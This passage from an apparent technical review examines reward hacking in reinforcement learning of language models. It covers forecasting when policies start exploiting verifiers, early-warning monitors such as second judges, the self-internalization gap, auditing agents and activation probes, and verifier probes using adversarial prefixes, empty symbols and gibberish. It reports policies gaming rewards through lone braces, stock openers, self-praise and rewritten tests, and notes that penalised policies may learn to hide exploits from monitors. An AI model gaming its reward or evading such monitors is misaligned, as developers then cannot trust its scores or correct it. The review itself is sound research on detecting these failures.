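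A baseline that used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five did worse than the forecast, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The forecast could hardly have been more accurate, because even a prediction at the centre of all ten runs would miss the five test runs by about 12%.

One of the eight set-ups, which uses a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. Most likely none of its runs reached an onset, in which case the scoring assigns the final step to both the forecast and the runs. The average error across the other seven set-ups is 12.9%.

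In the same comparison, two groups of five runs, identical except for the random seed, had median onsets that differed by 23.5% on average. The difference was 9% when easy problems came first and 45% when the most exploit-prone problems came last. A single run is even less reliable, so the gap between Huang and colleagues' onsets, 400 steps on one mathematics dataset and 450 on another, may not reflect any difference between the datasets. In Li and colleagues' experiment, whether the policy collapsed depended on the seed.

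The order of the training problems strongly affected when exploitation began. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orderings, then trained real policies with them. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, one of them easy-first. The share of honest correct solutions before onset was also higher, by a relative 4.7%.

The finding that exploits appear earlier with more responses per question holds for training steps, but may not hold for the total number of responses. Going from 16 to 64 responses per question quadruples the number of responses in each step. If exploits then appear at half the step number, the policy has still written twice as many responses before they appear.

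All of these runs took their reward from code tests, so it is unknown whether the method would work with a language model as the verifier. The main obstacle is measuring the starting exploit rates. SimHack can begin with a rate for every problem because a program can recognise a rigged test function. With a language-model verifier, one would first have to know which answers wrongly earn reward. Huang and colleagues' verifier accepted lone braces, for example, but nobody would have counted these among the untrained policy's answers without already suspecting that.

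## Which signals warn early, and how well they have been tested

Without a forecast like the one Deng and colleagues made for coding exploits, developers who train against a language-model verifier have to notice an exploit during the run. A good signal appears well before checked accuracy falls, rarely triggers in a healthy run and takes little compute compared with training. It should also be hard to evade, because a policy rewarded for avoiding an alarm may learn to avoid it while still exploiting the verifier. Most published tests measure only one or two of these properties.

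### Scoring a sample with a second judge

The most direct method is to have a second judge score some of the policy's responses at regular intervals and compute the reward gap. With 0/1 scores, a response adds 1 to the total if only the verifier accepts it, subtracts 1 if only the second judge does, and otherwise adds nothing. Suppose the two disagree on a share $D$ of responses in a healthy run, equally often in each direction. Chance then moves the gap measured on $n$ responses by about $\sqrt{D/n}$. To detect new false positives that widen the gap by $\delta$, one needs roughly

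$$n = \left(\frac{3.09\sqrt{D} + 1.28\sqrt{D+\delta-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

responses. The constant 3.09 allows one false alarm in a thousand checks, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of catching a gap of that size.

| Disagreement in a healthy run | Responses to detect +0.05 | Responses to detect +0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 860 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 9,800 |
| Separate samples for each judge, half accepted | 3,800 each | 24,000 each |

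The last row shows why both judges should score the same responses. With separate samples, one judge may get easier questions than the other. The 1,000 responses per checkpoint that Huang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.03 if the two judges normally disagreed on 4% of responses.

A second judge that misses many correct answers can raise false alarms when a run is going well. If that judge is a rule-based checker with a recall of 0.47, an improvement from 30% to 40% accuracy widens the gap between the verifier's score and the checker's by 0.053, even if the verifier is flawless.

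The longer the interval between checks, the later the alarm can come. If exploits start at 0.1% of responses and reach half at step 100, and the verifier accepts 90% of them, the growth model's first equation has the gap passing 0.02 at step 45 and 0.05 at step 59. Checking 2,200 responses every 50 steps takes about as many judgments as checking 400 every 9 steps. But the larger, less frequent check can miss the gap until step 95, when 41% of responses are exploits, while the smaller one catches it by about step 68, when 10% are. Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm over 500 steps from 1% to about 5%, but a second sample can quickly show whether an alarm is false.

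Independent scoring costs less than Mahmoud and colleagues suggest when they call their panel of three frontier models expensive. Their grading prompt covers a whole rubric in one call, although their main text counts three calls for every criterion. The panel therefore makes 900 calls per checkpoint and about 18,000 for a run, compared with almost a million for the training verifier, though each panel call costs more. The panel's verdicts provide both the independent score and the exploitation rate.

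With a hybrid verifier, the training program can count the responses that the rule-based checker rejected and the language-model verifier then accepted, without any extra checks. A lone brace can earn reward only this way, so the share of such responses must rise as the exploit spreads. In a step of 8,192 responses, a rise from 5% to 7% is about eight times the variation expected from chance. The share could also rise because the policy has begun to solve questions with complicated answers, so a sudden rise is a reason to have someone judge a few dozen of these responses.

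The policy gets no reward from the second judge, so training does not push it to fool that judge in particular. The policy can still fool the second judge by accident if the two judges share a weakness, as Liu and colleagues found with invented refusal policies.

### Searching responses for the reference answer

When answers are short names or dates, a text search can replace the second judge. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, searching 150 responses was enough to expose the exploit.

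Su reports that 85% of the exploiting policy's accepted responses lacked the reference, compared with 12% for the untrained model and 29% and 33% for two policies that showed no exploit. The 33% is based on only six responses that GPT-4o accepted, two of which lacked the reference. The number of accepted responses minus the number containing the reference is a more stable measure, and it was zero or negative for all three models without an exploit.

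Su applied the search only to responses from the end of training, so its lead time is unknown. Running it on saved responses from earlier checkpoints would show whether it detects the exploit before the judged score jumps. The search takes almost no compute, so a program can run it on every training response.

Searching responses for the reference answer is of little use in mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways. A reference such as "yes" or "3" also appears in wrong responses by chance. If the reward included this search, the policy could learn to list every plausible answer.

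### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for rubric training that needs no outside judge. It compares what the policy normally writes with what it writes when it can read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric for each of 300 prompts into the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses per prompt. The same policy then computes the log-probability of each response twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. Dividing by the response's length gives $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$, the averages per token. The self-internalization gap is the mean difference over all 3,000 responses:

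$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}\right)$$

If a response's log-probability averages −0.40 per token with the rubric and −0.60 without it, the response contributes −0.20, found by subtracting the first from the second. The mean over responses is normally negative because the policy wrote them with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. The negative of this mean estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

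The method works only if the responses written with the rubric remain good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. The panel's scores for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, about twice the policy's best scores without the rubric. Since the scores changed little, a widening gap suggests that the policy's ordinary responses have moved away from those written with the rubric.

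In all four main runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weak evidence that $\Delta$ can show when to stop training, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. For example, at the seven checkpoints listed earlier for the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the curve $1-e^{-t/100}$, where $t$ is the training step, even though that curve never falls and so could not signal when to stop.

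The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak verifier, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed, while with the strong verifier it kept improving to the end. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, but verifier reward peaked within 25 steps of the last checkpoint, so it never indicated that training should stop.

An error of 100 steps is large when the true peak is near step 200. The medical run with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 on HealthBench. Stopping it at step 100 would have given up about half of the improvement, and stopping at step 300 about a seventh. The actual errors were often smaller. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, $\Delta$ and the panel's reward peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, $\Delta$ peaked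 at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

In these three runs, the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13 points below the peak panel reward, on a scale of 100. The checkpoint with the highest verifier reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the peak. The losses are small partly because panel reward changes little around its peak, so many checkpoints score nearly as well.

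The signal gives little or no advance warning, because a peak can be recognised only after several lower values have followed it. It also can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, $\Delta$ kept improving even though judges without the rubric eventually preferred the starting model.

Growing response length might also explain the signal. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it does not, because responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. This rules out the idea that longer responses close the gap, but they could still have widened it.

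The evidence comes from six runs, all with Qwen2.5 models and one random seed each. The extra sampling increases the number of responses the policy generates by about 6%. If the gap became part of the reward, the policy could close it by learning to ignore rubrics in its prompt, so using the gap only for monitoring is safer.

### Agents that audit the training log

CHERRL is useful for testing detectors because it is known when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues gave every detector the training step, prompt and response, and gave most of them the rubric and total reward as well. They withheld the separate rubric scores and bonuses, which would have revealed the exploit.

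Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading responses, running Python code and tracking hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing early and late responses. If a feature has become more common, the agent measures its frequency at steps in between to narrow down when the rise began.

Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor. The monitor is a language model that judges three responses, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These are the onsets that three of the detectors reported:

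| Exploit | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Stock phrases, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Words such as "empower", VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Rigid structure, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
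| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

RHDA's dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the gradual rigid-structure exploit, where its answer was still within the reference range. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, was off by 33 steps on average, so RHDA's search procedure probably helped. Showing the fixed monitor the reward did not help. It still missed three runs, and its dates for the others were further off.

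The detectors analysed logs of finished runs, so these results show how well they can date an exploit afterwards. An alert dated step 86 may depend on responses the policy wrote much later. One exploratory run illustrates how much these later responses matter. The agent, using a different model, compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the "empower" exploit but dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

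A test of early warning would cut off the log at successive steps and record when the agent first raises an alert. Each RHDA audit costs about five cents, so auditing a 500-step training run every 25 steps would cost around a dollar.

The false-alarm rate is unknown, because all six runs contained an exploit. Wang and colleagues had two CHERRL runs without an onset but did not include them in this test. Some of the early dates, such as step 121 for the rigid structure, look like false alarms. With Haiku, a smaller model, Claude Code placed one self-praise onset at step 158, about 300 steps too early.

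The agent can also date an exploit accurately but misidentify it. A second version of RHDA dated the HealthBench self-praise to within one step, but described it as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong part of the verifier.

Repeated trials of RHDA on the same run differed by about 8 steps, compared with roughly 160 for the fixed monitor. *RH-Detect* (2026) examines whether language models detect exploits equally well across different kinds of data by comparing six models from five families on datasets from several research groups.

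### Signals from the policy's activations

Other detectors use the policy's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. In principle, these could reveal an exploit even when the text looks normal.

*From Rebound to Remedy* looks for a direction in the activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on topics other than coding. In one pair, the first sentence proposes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second proposes fixing the problem. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs. The resulting direction correctly separated all 20 remaining pairs.

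A response's score is how far its activations point in this direction. In the coding runs where the policy could overwrite its tests, the mean score rose with the share of exploits, while it stayed flat in runs without that loophole. The direction separated exploits from other responses with an AUC of 97, meaning a random exploit scored higher than a random other response 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 51 and 57, close to the 50 expected by chance.

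An AUC of 97 is still a weak basis for judging single responses when exploits are rare. If the scores of honest and exploiting responses follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses catches about 63% of exploits. In a training step with 1,000 responses, 1% of them exploits, it would flag about 6 exploits and 10 honest responses. The total number of flagged responses per step is more useful. An alarm set at 22 would go off by chance less than once in a thousand steps, and would go off about nine times in ten when 3% of responses are exploits.

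These exploits all rewrite the same test function, so a text search can find them more easily than an activation signal can. An activation signal would be more valuable for exploits that nobody knows how to search for, such as a formatting habit that a judge happens to reward. Wu and Tang's experiments don't show whether the shortcut direction would respond to those. The score rose alongside the exploits, so there is also no evidence that it gives early warning.

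Wu and Tang also used the score as a penalty during training. The share of test responses that exploited the loophole fell from nearly all to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini's accuracy without access to the tests recovered to 12.0%, about three points below the policy trained without the loophole. A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts worked almost as well, with exploit rates of 31.6% and 23.6%.

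Penalising the score makes it a less reliable warning, because the policy can lower it either by exploiting less or by changing how its activations represent the exploit. Deng and colleagues warn that interventions during training encourage models to hide exploits, and a survey by Wang and colleagues (not the CHERRL team) raises the same concern about any signal that feeds back into training. Wu and Tang's AUC comes from runs without the penalty. Measuring it again on the exploits that survived the penalty would show how much of the signal remains.

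Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a more elaborate detector. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down both copies' activations into features that are mostly inactive, and trained simple classifiers on those features to tell the copies apart. They scored each response by averaging the classifiers' outputs over tokens and layers.

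They tested the detector on models fine-tuned with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 and was lowest for Llama at 5%, one of the cases most like the start of an exploit.

Wilhelm and colleagues report "early" detection, meaning early in a response. The signal was strongest near the beginning of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. They compared separately fine-tuned models instead of following one policy through training, so their results don't measure lead time in training steps. The detector also must be trained on a model that already exploits its reward. Wu and Tang's direction comes from general sentences, which makes it easier to apply before anyone has found an exploit.

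Changes in the policy's weights may also signal exploitation. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that, on mathematical reasoning, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in exploited runs than in clean ones. Keeping the updates within directions taken from clean training delayed the exploits. The method therefore needs a clean run, or something close to one, for comparison.

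The search for internal signs of exploitation predates verifier training. In earlier preference training, a reward model learned from comparisons between responses, and its internal representations of normal responses formed a compact cluster. When a policy over-optimized the reward, the representations of its responses fell well outside that cluster. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the Cluster Separation Index, which treats extreme outliers as an early sign of this over-optimization. A general-purpose language model used as a verifier has no such cluster from reward training, so the index can't be applied to it directly.

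EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the policy to exploit the reward, then had the original policy continue from the copy's reasoning, which made exploits more common. They used importance sampling to correct for how unlikely the original policy was to write that reasoning on its own. Early in training, the corrected estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The method also requires examples of the exploit, so it can only track exploits that are already known.

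### Probing the verifier before training

The earliest warning comes from testing the verifier before training. A developer can submit empty answers, stock opening phrases and other worthless responses, and count how many the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of attack on 471 questions. This takes about 6,100 verdicts, fewer than the 8,192 responses in one of their training steps.

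The table shows acceptance rates in percent for the four language-model verifiers also used in training. An adversarial prefix is a sentence asserting that the answer is correct.

| Verifier | Adversarial prefix | Answer explanation | Empty symbol | Gibberish | Exploit seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 35.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | yes |
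| general-verifier | 22.1 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 18.1 | no |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | no |

Three verifiers did badly on the probe, but the policy exploited only one of them. As predictions of what happens in a particular run, the other two results were false alarms. Huang and colleagues suspect, however, that the untrained verifier went unexploited only because the policy was too weak. If so, the probe was correct about that verifier, and a stronger policy might have exploited it. Either way, a bad probe result is a reason to fix the verifier, but it does not predict a collapse.

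A verifier that does well on this test can still fail in training. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of empty symbols and no gibberish in the test, but it accepted bare openers as the judge in Zhao and colleagues' run. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues normally left the question out of the prompt for untrained verifiers, and Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted far fewer openers when the question was left out of its prompt. A probe should therefore use the exact prompt and answer format of the planned run.

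Larger verifiers are not necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the answer-explanation attacks, while the 14B and 72B versions accepted none. A low acceptance rate does not guarantee safety either, since even a trigger that works 5% of the time can increase reward on the hardest questions.

Su's judge favoured tidy formatting, a weakness that fixed lists of worthless answers would probably not have exposed. Su's reformatting test could have exposed it without a trained policy, because headings and bullets raised even the untrained model's score. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a related method, Evaluator Stress Tests, which makes controlled changes to the policy's responses during training to see how the score changes.

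The policy can't evade a probe that doesn't involve it, but it can find a trigger missing from the probe's list. The developer can then add that trigger for the next run.

### What an alarm permits

If the training program saves checkpoints, pausing a run loses little work, so even a weak alarm can justify pausing for an hour to read responses. Going back to an earlier checkpoint requires an estimate of when the exploit began. The early end of the estimated range is safer, because the exploit was spreading before the reward curve showed it.

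Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not remove the exploit. In the growth-model example above, a developer who returns to step 40 still has exploits in 1.6% of responses. With the same verifier, exploits will appear in half of the responses 60 steps later. Only changing the verifier or its prompt prevents this, and the developer usually needs to know the trigger to make that change. The self-internalization gap can suggest when to stop but doesn't identify a trigger. To look for one, the developer can read responses that are unusually short or on which a second judge disagrees with the verifier.

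| Signal | Lead time | False alarms | Cost | Can training evade it? | What an alarm permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing the verifier | Before the first step | Two of three flagged verifiers not exploited | Less than one step of verdicts | No, but the list may omit a trigger | Changing the verifier or prompt before training |
| Second judge on a sample | Depends on sample size and interval | Adjustable, if the judge misses few correct answers | Hundreds to thousands of verdicts per check | Only through shared weaknesses | Stopping, going back, and replacing the verifier once the trigger is known |
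| Search for the reference answer | Not measured | None in three models without an exploit | Almost nothing | Yes, if rewarded | Stopping, then reading the accepted responses without a match |
| Count of very short responses | Before mean length, by calculation | Possible if honest answers get shorter | Almost nothing | Yes, with a longer exploit | Reading those responses |
| Self-internalization gap | Little or none | None in two runs with a strong verifier | About 6% more sampling | Probably, if rewarded | Stopping or choosing an earlier checkpoint |
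| Auditing agent (RHDA) | Not tested during a run | Not measured | About five cents per audit | Not tested | Going back, and repairing the verifier after confirming the trigger |
| Shortcut direction | None shown | Flat in clean coding runs | Reading activations for each response | Probably, if penalised | Reading the highest-scoring responses |
| Entropy threshold | No reliable lead | Frequent, since healthy runs vary widely | Almost nothing | Yes, with varied exploits | A closer look at the run |

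## Other failures that draw the same curves

A run can show several of these warning signs even when its verifier grades every answer correctly. Responses also get shorter when the policy learns to leave out its reasoning steps, entropy falls when the updates are faulty, and a reward gap opens when the second judge makes mistakes. Replacing the verifier would not fix these problems.

### Short answers that are correct

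In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest run of values that can be picked in order, skipping any others, so that each is larger than the last. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, with length 3. One version of the reward checked only the length. After a few updates, the policy dropped its reasoning and gave terse final answers, and mean response length fell sharply. Its answers also varied less across samples. The chance that at least one of 256 samples was right was barely higher than the chance that their majority answer was right, so entropy had probably fallen too.

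Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had a similar length curve, but here the checker made no mistakes, and the policy's majority answer was right more often than before training. Alam and Rastogi tried to predict the policy's answers from simple features of each list, such as its length and how often the values rise. These features explained none of the variation in the answers before training and 74% afterwards. The policy had apparently learned to estimate the number from such features, and it seldom named the right rows.

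Rescoring the final answers distinguishes this case from an exploit, because a second checker finds the same numbers correct. Correct numbers don't show that the policy has solved the task, however. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the intended reward includes valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By that standard the reward is flawed, and checking the same number more accurately would not help. Giving a tenth of the reward for the right format kept responses near their original length, but the policy still rarely found the right rows. Rewarding the exact rows raised the share of lists on which the majority of 256 samples named them correctly from about 8% to 42%.

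In a more drastic case from the same study, Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the first step of a scheduling task, which is to sort the activities by finishing time. Accuracy on the task itself fell to nearly zero because the policy gave the sorted list as its final answer. The checker again applied its criterion correctly. The policy recovered if they switched to rewarding the correct answer after 10 updates, but if they switched after 30, it no longer improved even on the training questions.

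Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, describe a case that is harder to classify. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. Each response scored plus or minus 3 points for the choice, plus or minus half a point depending on whether it included a reasoning tag, and the same again for "Answer:". Near step 24,000, responses suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. Length then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to its earlier level.

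Mule and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the format points can't explain the recovery. A policy that always earns both format points and chooses correctly with probability $a$ has a mean reward of $6a - 2$, so returning to the old reward requires about the old accuracy. Mule and colleagues also report that held-out accuracy rose from 25.31% before training to 72.73% with this training method. A pair counts only if the model picks the right idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing gives 25%. They use the same name for this run and a later, modified version, so the 72.73% could come from either.

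The nine-token answers do not exploit the reward for choosing between ideas, because the policy was still doing that task. They do exploit the half point meant for reasoning, which the policy collected without doing any. But a policy that reasoned would have earned the half point too, so the half point gave it no incentive to stop reasoning. More likely, the very long responses hit the 3,600-token limit before reaching an answer, and short ones were the safest alternative. Mule and colleagues then penalised responses under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, and the policy began to exploit the new length rule by repeating three or four sentences before its choice.

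### Changes that come from the update

The loss function alone can change response length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, with two loss functions and otherwise identical settings. Responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shrank with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO).

GRPO limits how far an update can change each token's probability, while GSPO applies the limit to the whole response and discards all of its tokens if it exceeds the limit. With the usual settings, GSPO discards more rejected responses than accepted ones, so the accepted ones dominate the update. Dividing by length then gives the tokens of short accepted responses the most weight. Multiplying each response's contribution by its length stopped response length from collapsing, and accuracy on AIME 2024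 was up to 6.9 points higher than with GSPO. Response length under GSPO also depended on the training data. It collapsed on a dataset of image questions but grew when harder mathematics problems were added.

The most direct test is to change the loss function and keep the verifier. If responses then stop getting shorter, the verifier was probably not the main cause, although a loss that favours short accepted responses would also speed up an exploit that relies on short responses. The distribution of lengths is easier to check. A biased loss should make most responses somewhat shorter, whereas an exploit that uses a stock phrase adds a separate cluster of very short ones.

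Entropy can go wrong for reasons even further from the verifier. Most training setups use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. For every token they computed

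$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}}$$

If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the generating program gives it 0.40, $\rho$ is 1.25. They logged the standard deviation of $\rho$ over all tokens in a step, which would be zero if both programs gave each token the same probability.

The discrepancy grew during training, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Dong and colleagues attribute this to misassigned credit. The mismatch adds a term to what the algorithm maximises, approximately

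$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{i,t} \mathrm{Cov}\left(X_{i,t},\, \rho_{i,t}^{-1}\right)$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in response $i$ to the intended objective. The updates can increase this term by making the mismatch depend on a token's advantage, which has nothing to do with solving problems. When the researchers corrected the token weights for the mismatch, the discrepancy grew more slowly, entropy declined more slowly and validation scores improved. Stronger token-level clipping, which is meant to stabilise training, went along with faster growth.

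They contrast this failure with reward hacking because it needs no flaw in the verifier. A developer can recognise it by logging the standard deviation of $\rho$ beside the reward gap. If the policy is getting worse at the questions, an accurate verifier will reject more of its answers, so verifier reward falls along with checked accuracy. In an exploited run, verifier reward stays high or rises. But a growing discrepancy does not rule out an exploit, since a run can have both problems.

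### Reward gaps without an exploit

A gap between verifier reward and checked accuracy has at least four other possible causes. Two more curves, checked accuracy on the training questions and verifier reward on new ones, separate most of them:

| Cause of the gap | Checked accuracy, training questions | Verifier reward, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Stalls or falls | Rises |
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls |
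| Memorised wrong references | Stalls or falls | Stalls, if the new references are correct |
| Leaky code tests | Rises, at a steady distance below the reward | Rises |
| Check that rejects correct answers | Appears to stall or fall | Rises |

Overfitting can produce a plateau that looks like the result of an exploit, even when the accepted answers are correct. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on only eight mathematics problems, with rewards based on the known answers. Training reward came within 1% of its maximum at step 55. By then the policy had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, and it gained nothing more afterwards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained the same way, took until step 302 to come that close to its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points.

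Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the answer, and for Llama on mathematics it often did not. A correct answer after irrelevant reasoning may only mean that the policy has memorised the answer, but someone reading the responses could mistake this for exploiting the verifier.

If the memorised references are wrong, the gap appears on the training questions too. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same whether they corrupted none of the references or 90% of them, but its benchmark scores were lower once they had corrupted half. A verifier can compare an answer with a wrong reference correctly, so a second checker that uses the same reference will agree with it. Only someone who solves the problem independently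 will notice the mistake.

Leaky code tests produce a gap from the start. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares policies trained on the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, with policies trained on about 105 tests per task for the same tasks. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two groups of policies differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, and both had improved.

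The share of false positives reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow, even when the experiment ran twice as long. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. An audit of 16 sampled solutions per task before training predicted well which tasks would later give undeserved reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). A flat gap at step 50 is weaker evidence that the model isn't learning to exploit the verifier, because the gap also looks flat before an exploit spreads. The experiment used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn to seek out the verifier's errors.

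The last row of the table is the most troublesome because it matches the first. The share of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects depends heavily on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Of about 226,000 rejected responses in another audit, 38.5% were correct.

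The gap can also grow when the policy changes how it writes its answers. Suppose 60% of its answers are correct throughout training, the verifier grades them all correctly, and the second check at first accepts every correct answer. If the policy then switches to a notation in which the check accepts only 54% of the correct answers, the accuracy measured by the check falls from 0.60 to 0.32 and the gap rises from 0 to 0.28, although the policy's ability hasn't changed. The cause can't be identified from the curves, but a person who reads twenty of the responses on which the verifier and the check disagree will see it at once.

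### Majority votes in place of a verifier

Some methods use a majority vote instead of a reference answer. The policy answers a question several times, and each response earns reward if it matches the most common answer. This often helps at first. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found that, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training on true answers early on. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while validation accuracy fell, and entropy dropped faster than with true answers.

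*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in several models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct responses in one of these runs fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while training reward rose. Ye and colleagues also counted the different final answers in each batch and found that, as accuracy collapsed, the policy came to give the same answer to every question in a batch, and eventually the same answer across batches. When all eight responses to a question give the same answer, each receives full reward.

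As more responses agree on a wrong answer, the reward becomes less accurate, even if the majority answer stays the same. Suppose two of eight responses to a question say 12, one gives the correct answer, 15, and the other five all differ. The majority vote wrongly rewards two responses and wrongly rejects one, so five of its eight verdicts are right and the mean reward is 0.25. If all eight responses later say 12, every verdict is wrong, but the mean reward rises to 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct verdicts in He and colleagues' run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps.

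The collapse can look as sudden as an exploit for the same mathematical reason. In He and colleagues' analysis, the best policy for one round of voting raises the log-odds of the majority answer by $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. A real update raises them by less, but if each update raises them by a similar amount, the share of responses that give the majority answer follows the same S-shaped curve as in the growth model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes such a jump, in which the reward and the KL penalty surged as held-out accuracy collapsed.

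Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found low overall KL divergence in a collapsed majority-vote run. Averaging over tokens may explain the difference. In their runs, the divergence rose sharply on the final-answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. Three answer tokens with a divergence of 5 nats each add only 0.025 nats per token to the average of a 600-token response. When they blocked the updates to the answer tokens, training no longer collapsed, which supports their view that the problem starts with those tokens.

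*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that it is still an open question when training on majority votes works. In experiments by He and colleagues, training never collapsed within 600 steps on 32 or 128 questions, but always collapsed on 512 or more. Rahman and colleagues found that only models specialised in mathematics benefited. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after step 500.

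The reward and accuracy curves look the same for this failure as for an exploited verifier, but the training configuration distinguishes the two because it records where the reward came from. A small experiment can also distinguish them, by placing the rewarded response in a group where most responses agree on a different answer. A collapsed majority answer loses its reward there, while a lone brace that fools a language-model verifier keeps its reward because the verifier's judgment doesn't depend on the other responses.

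### An ordered diagnosis

Four checks separate most of these cases, and it makes sense to do the easiest first. Here is an invented log from a mathematics run with a language model as the verifier. A rule-based checker scores the same responses without affecting the reward, and the program averages entropy within each response before averaging across responses.

| Step | Verifier reward | Rule-based check | Mean length (tokens) | Entropy per token |
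|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 600 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 594 | 0.30 |
| 340 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 541 | 0.28 |
| 380 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 303 | 0.18 |

Every column is consistent with an exploit, but also with a policy that has learned to answer correctly without showing its work, in a notation that the rule-based checker cannot read.

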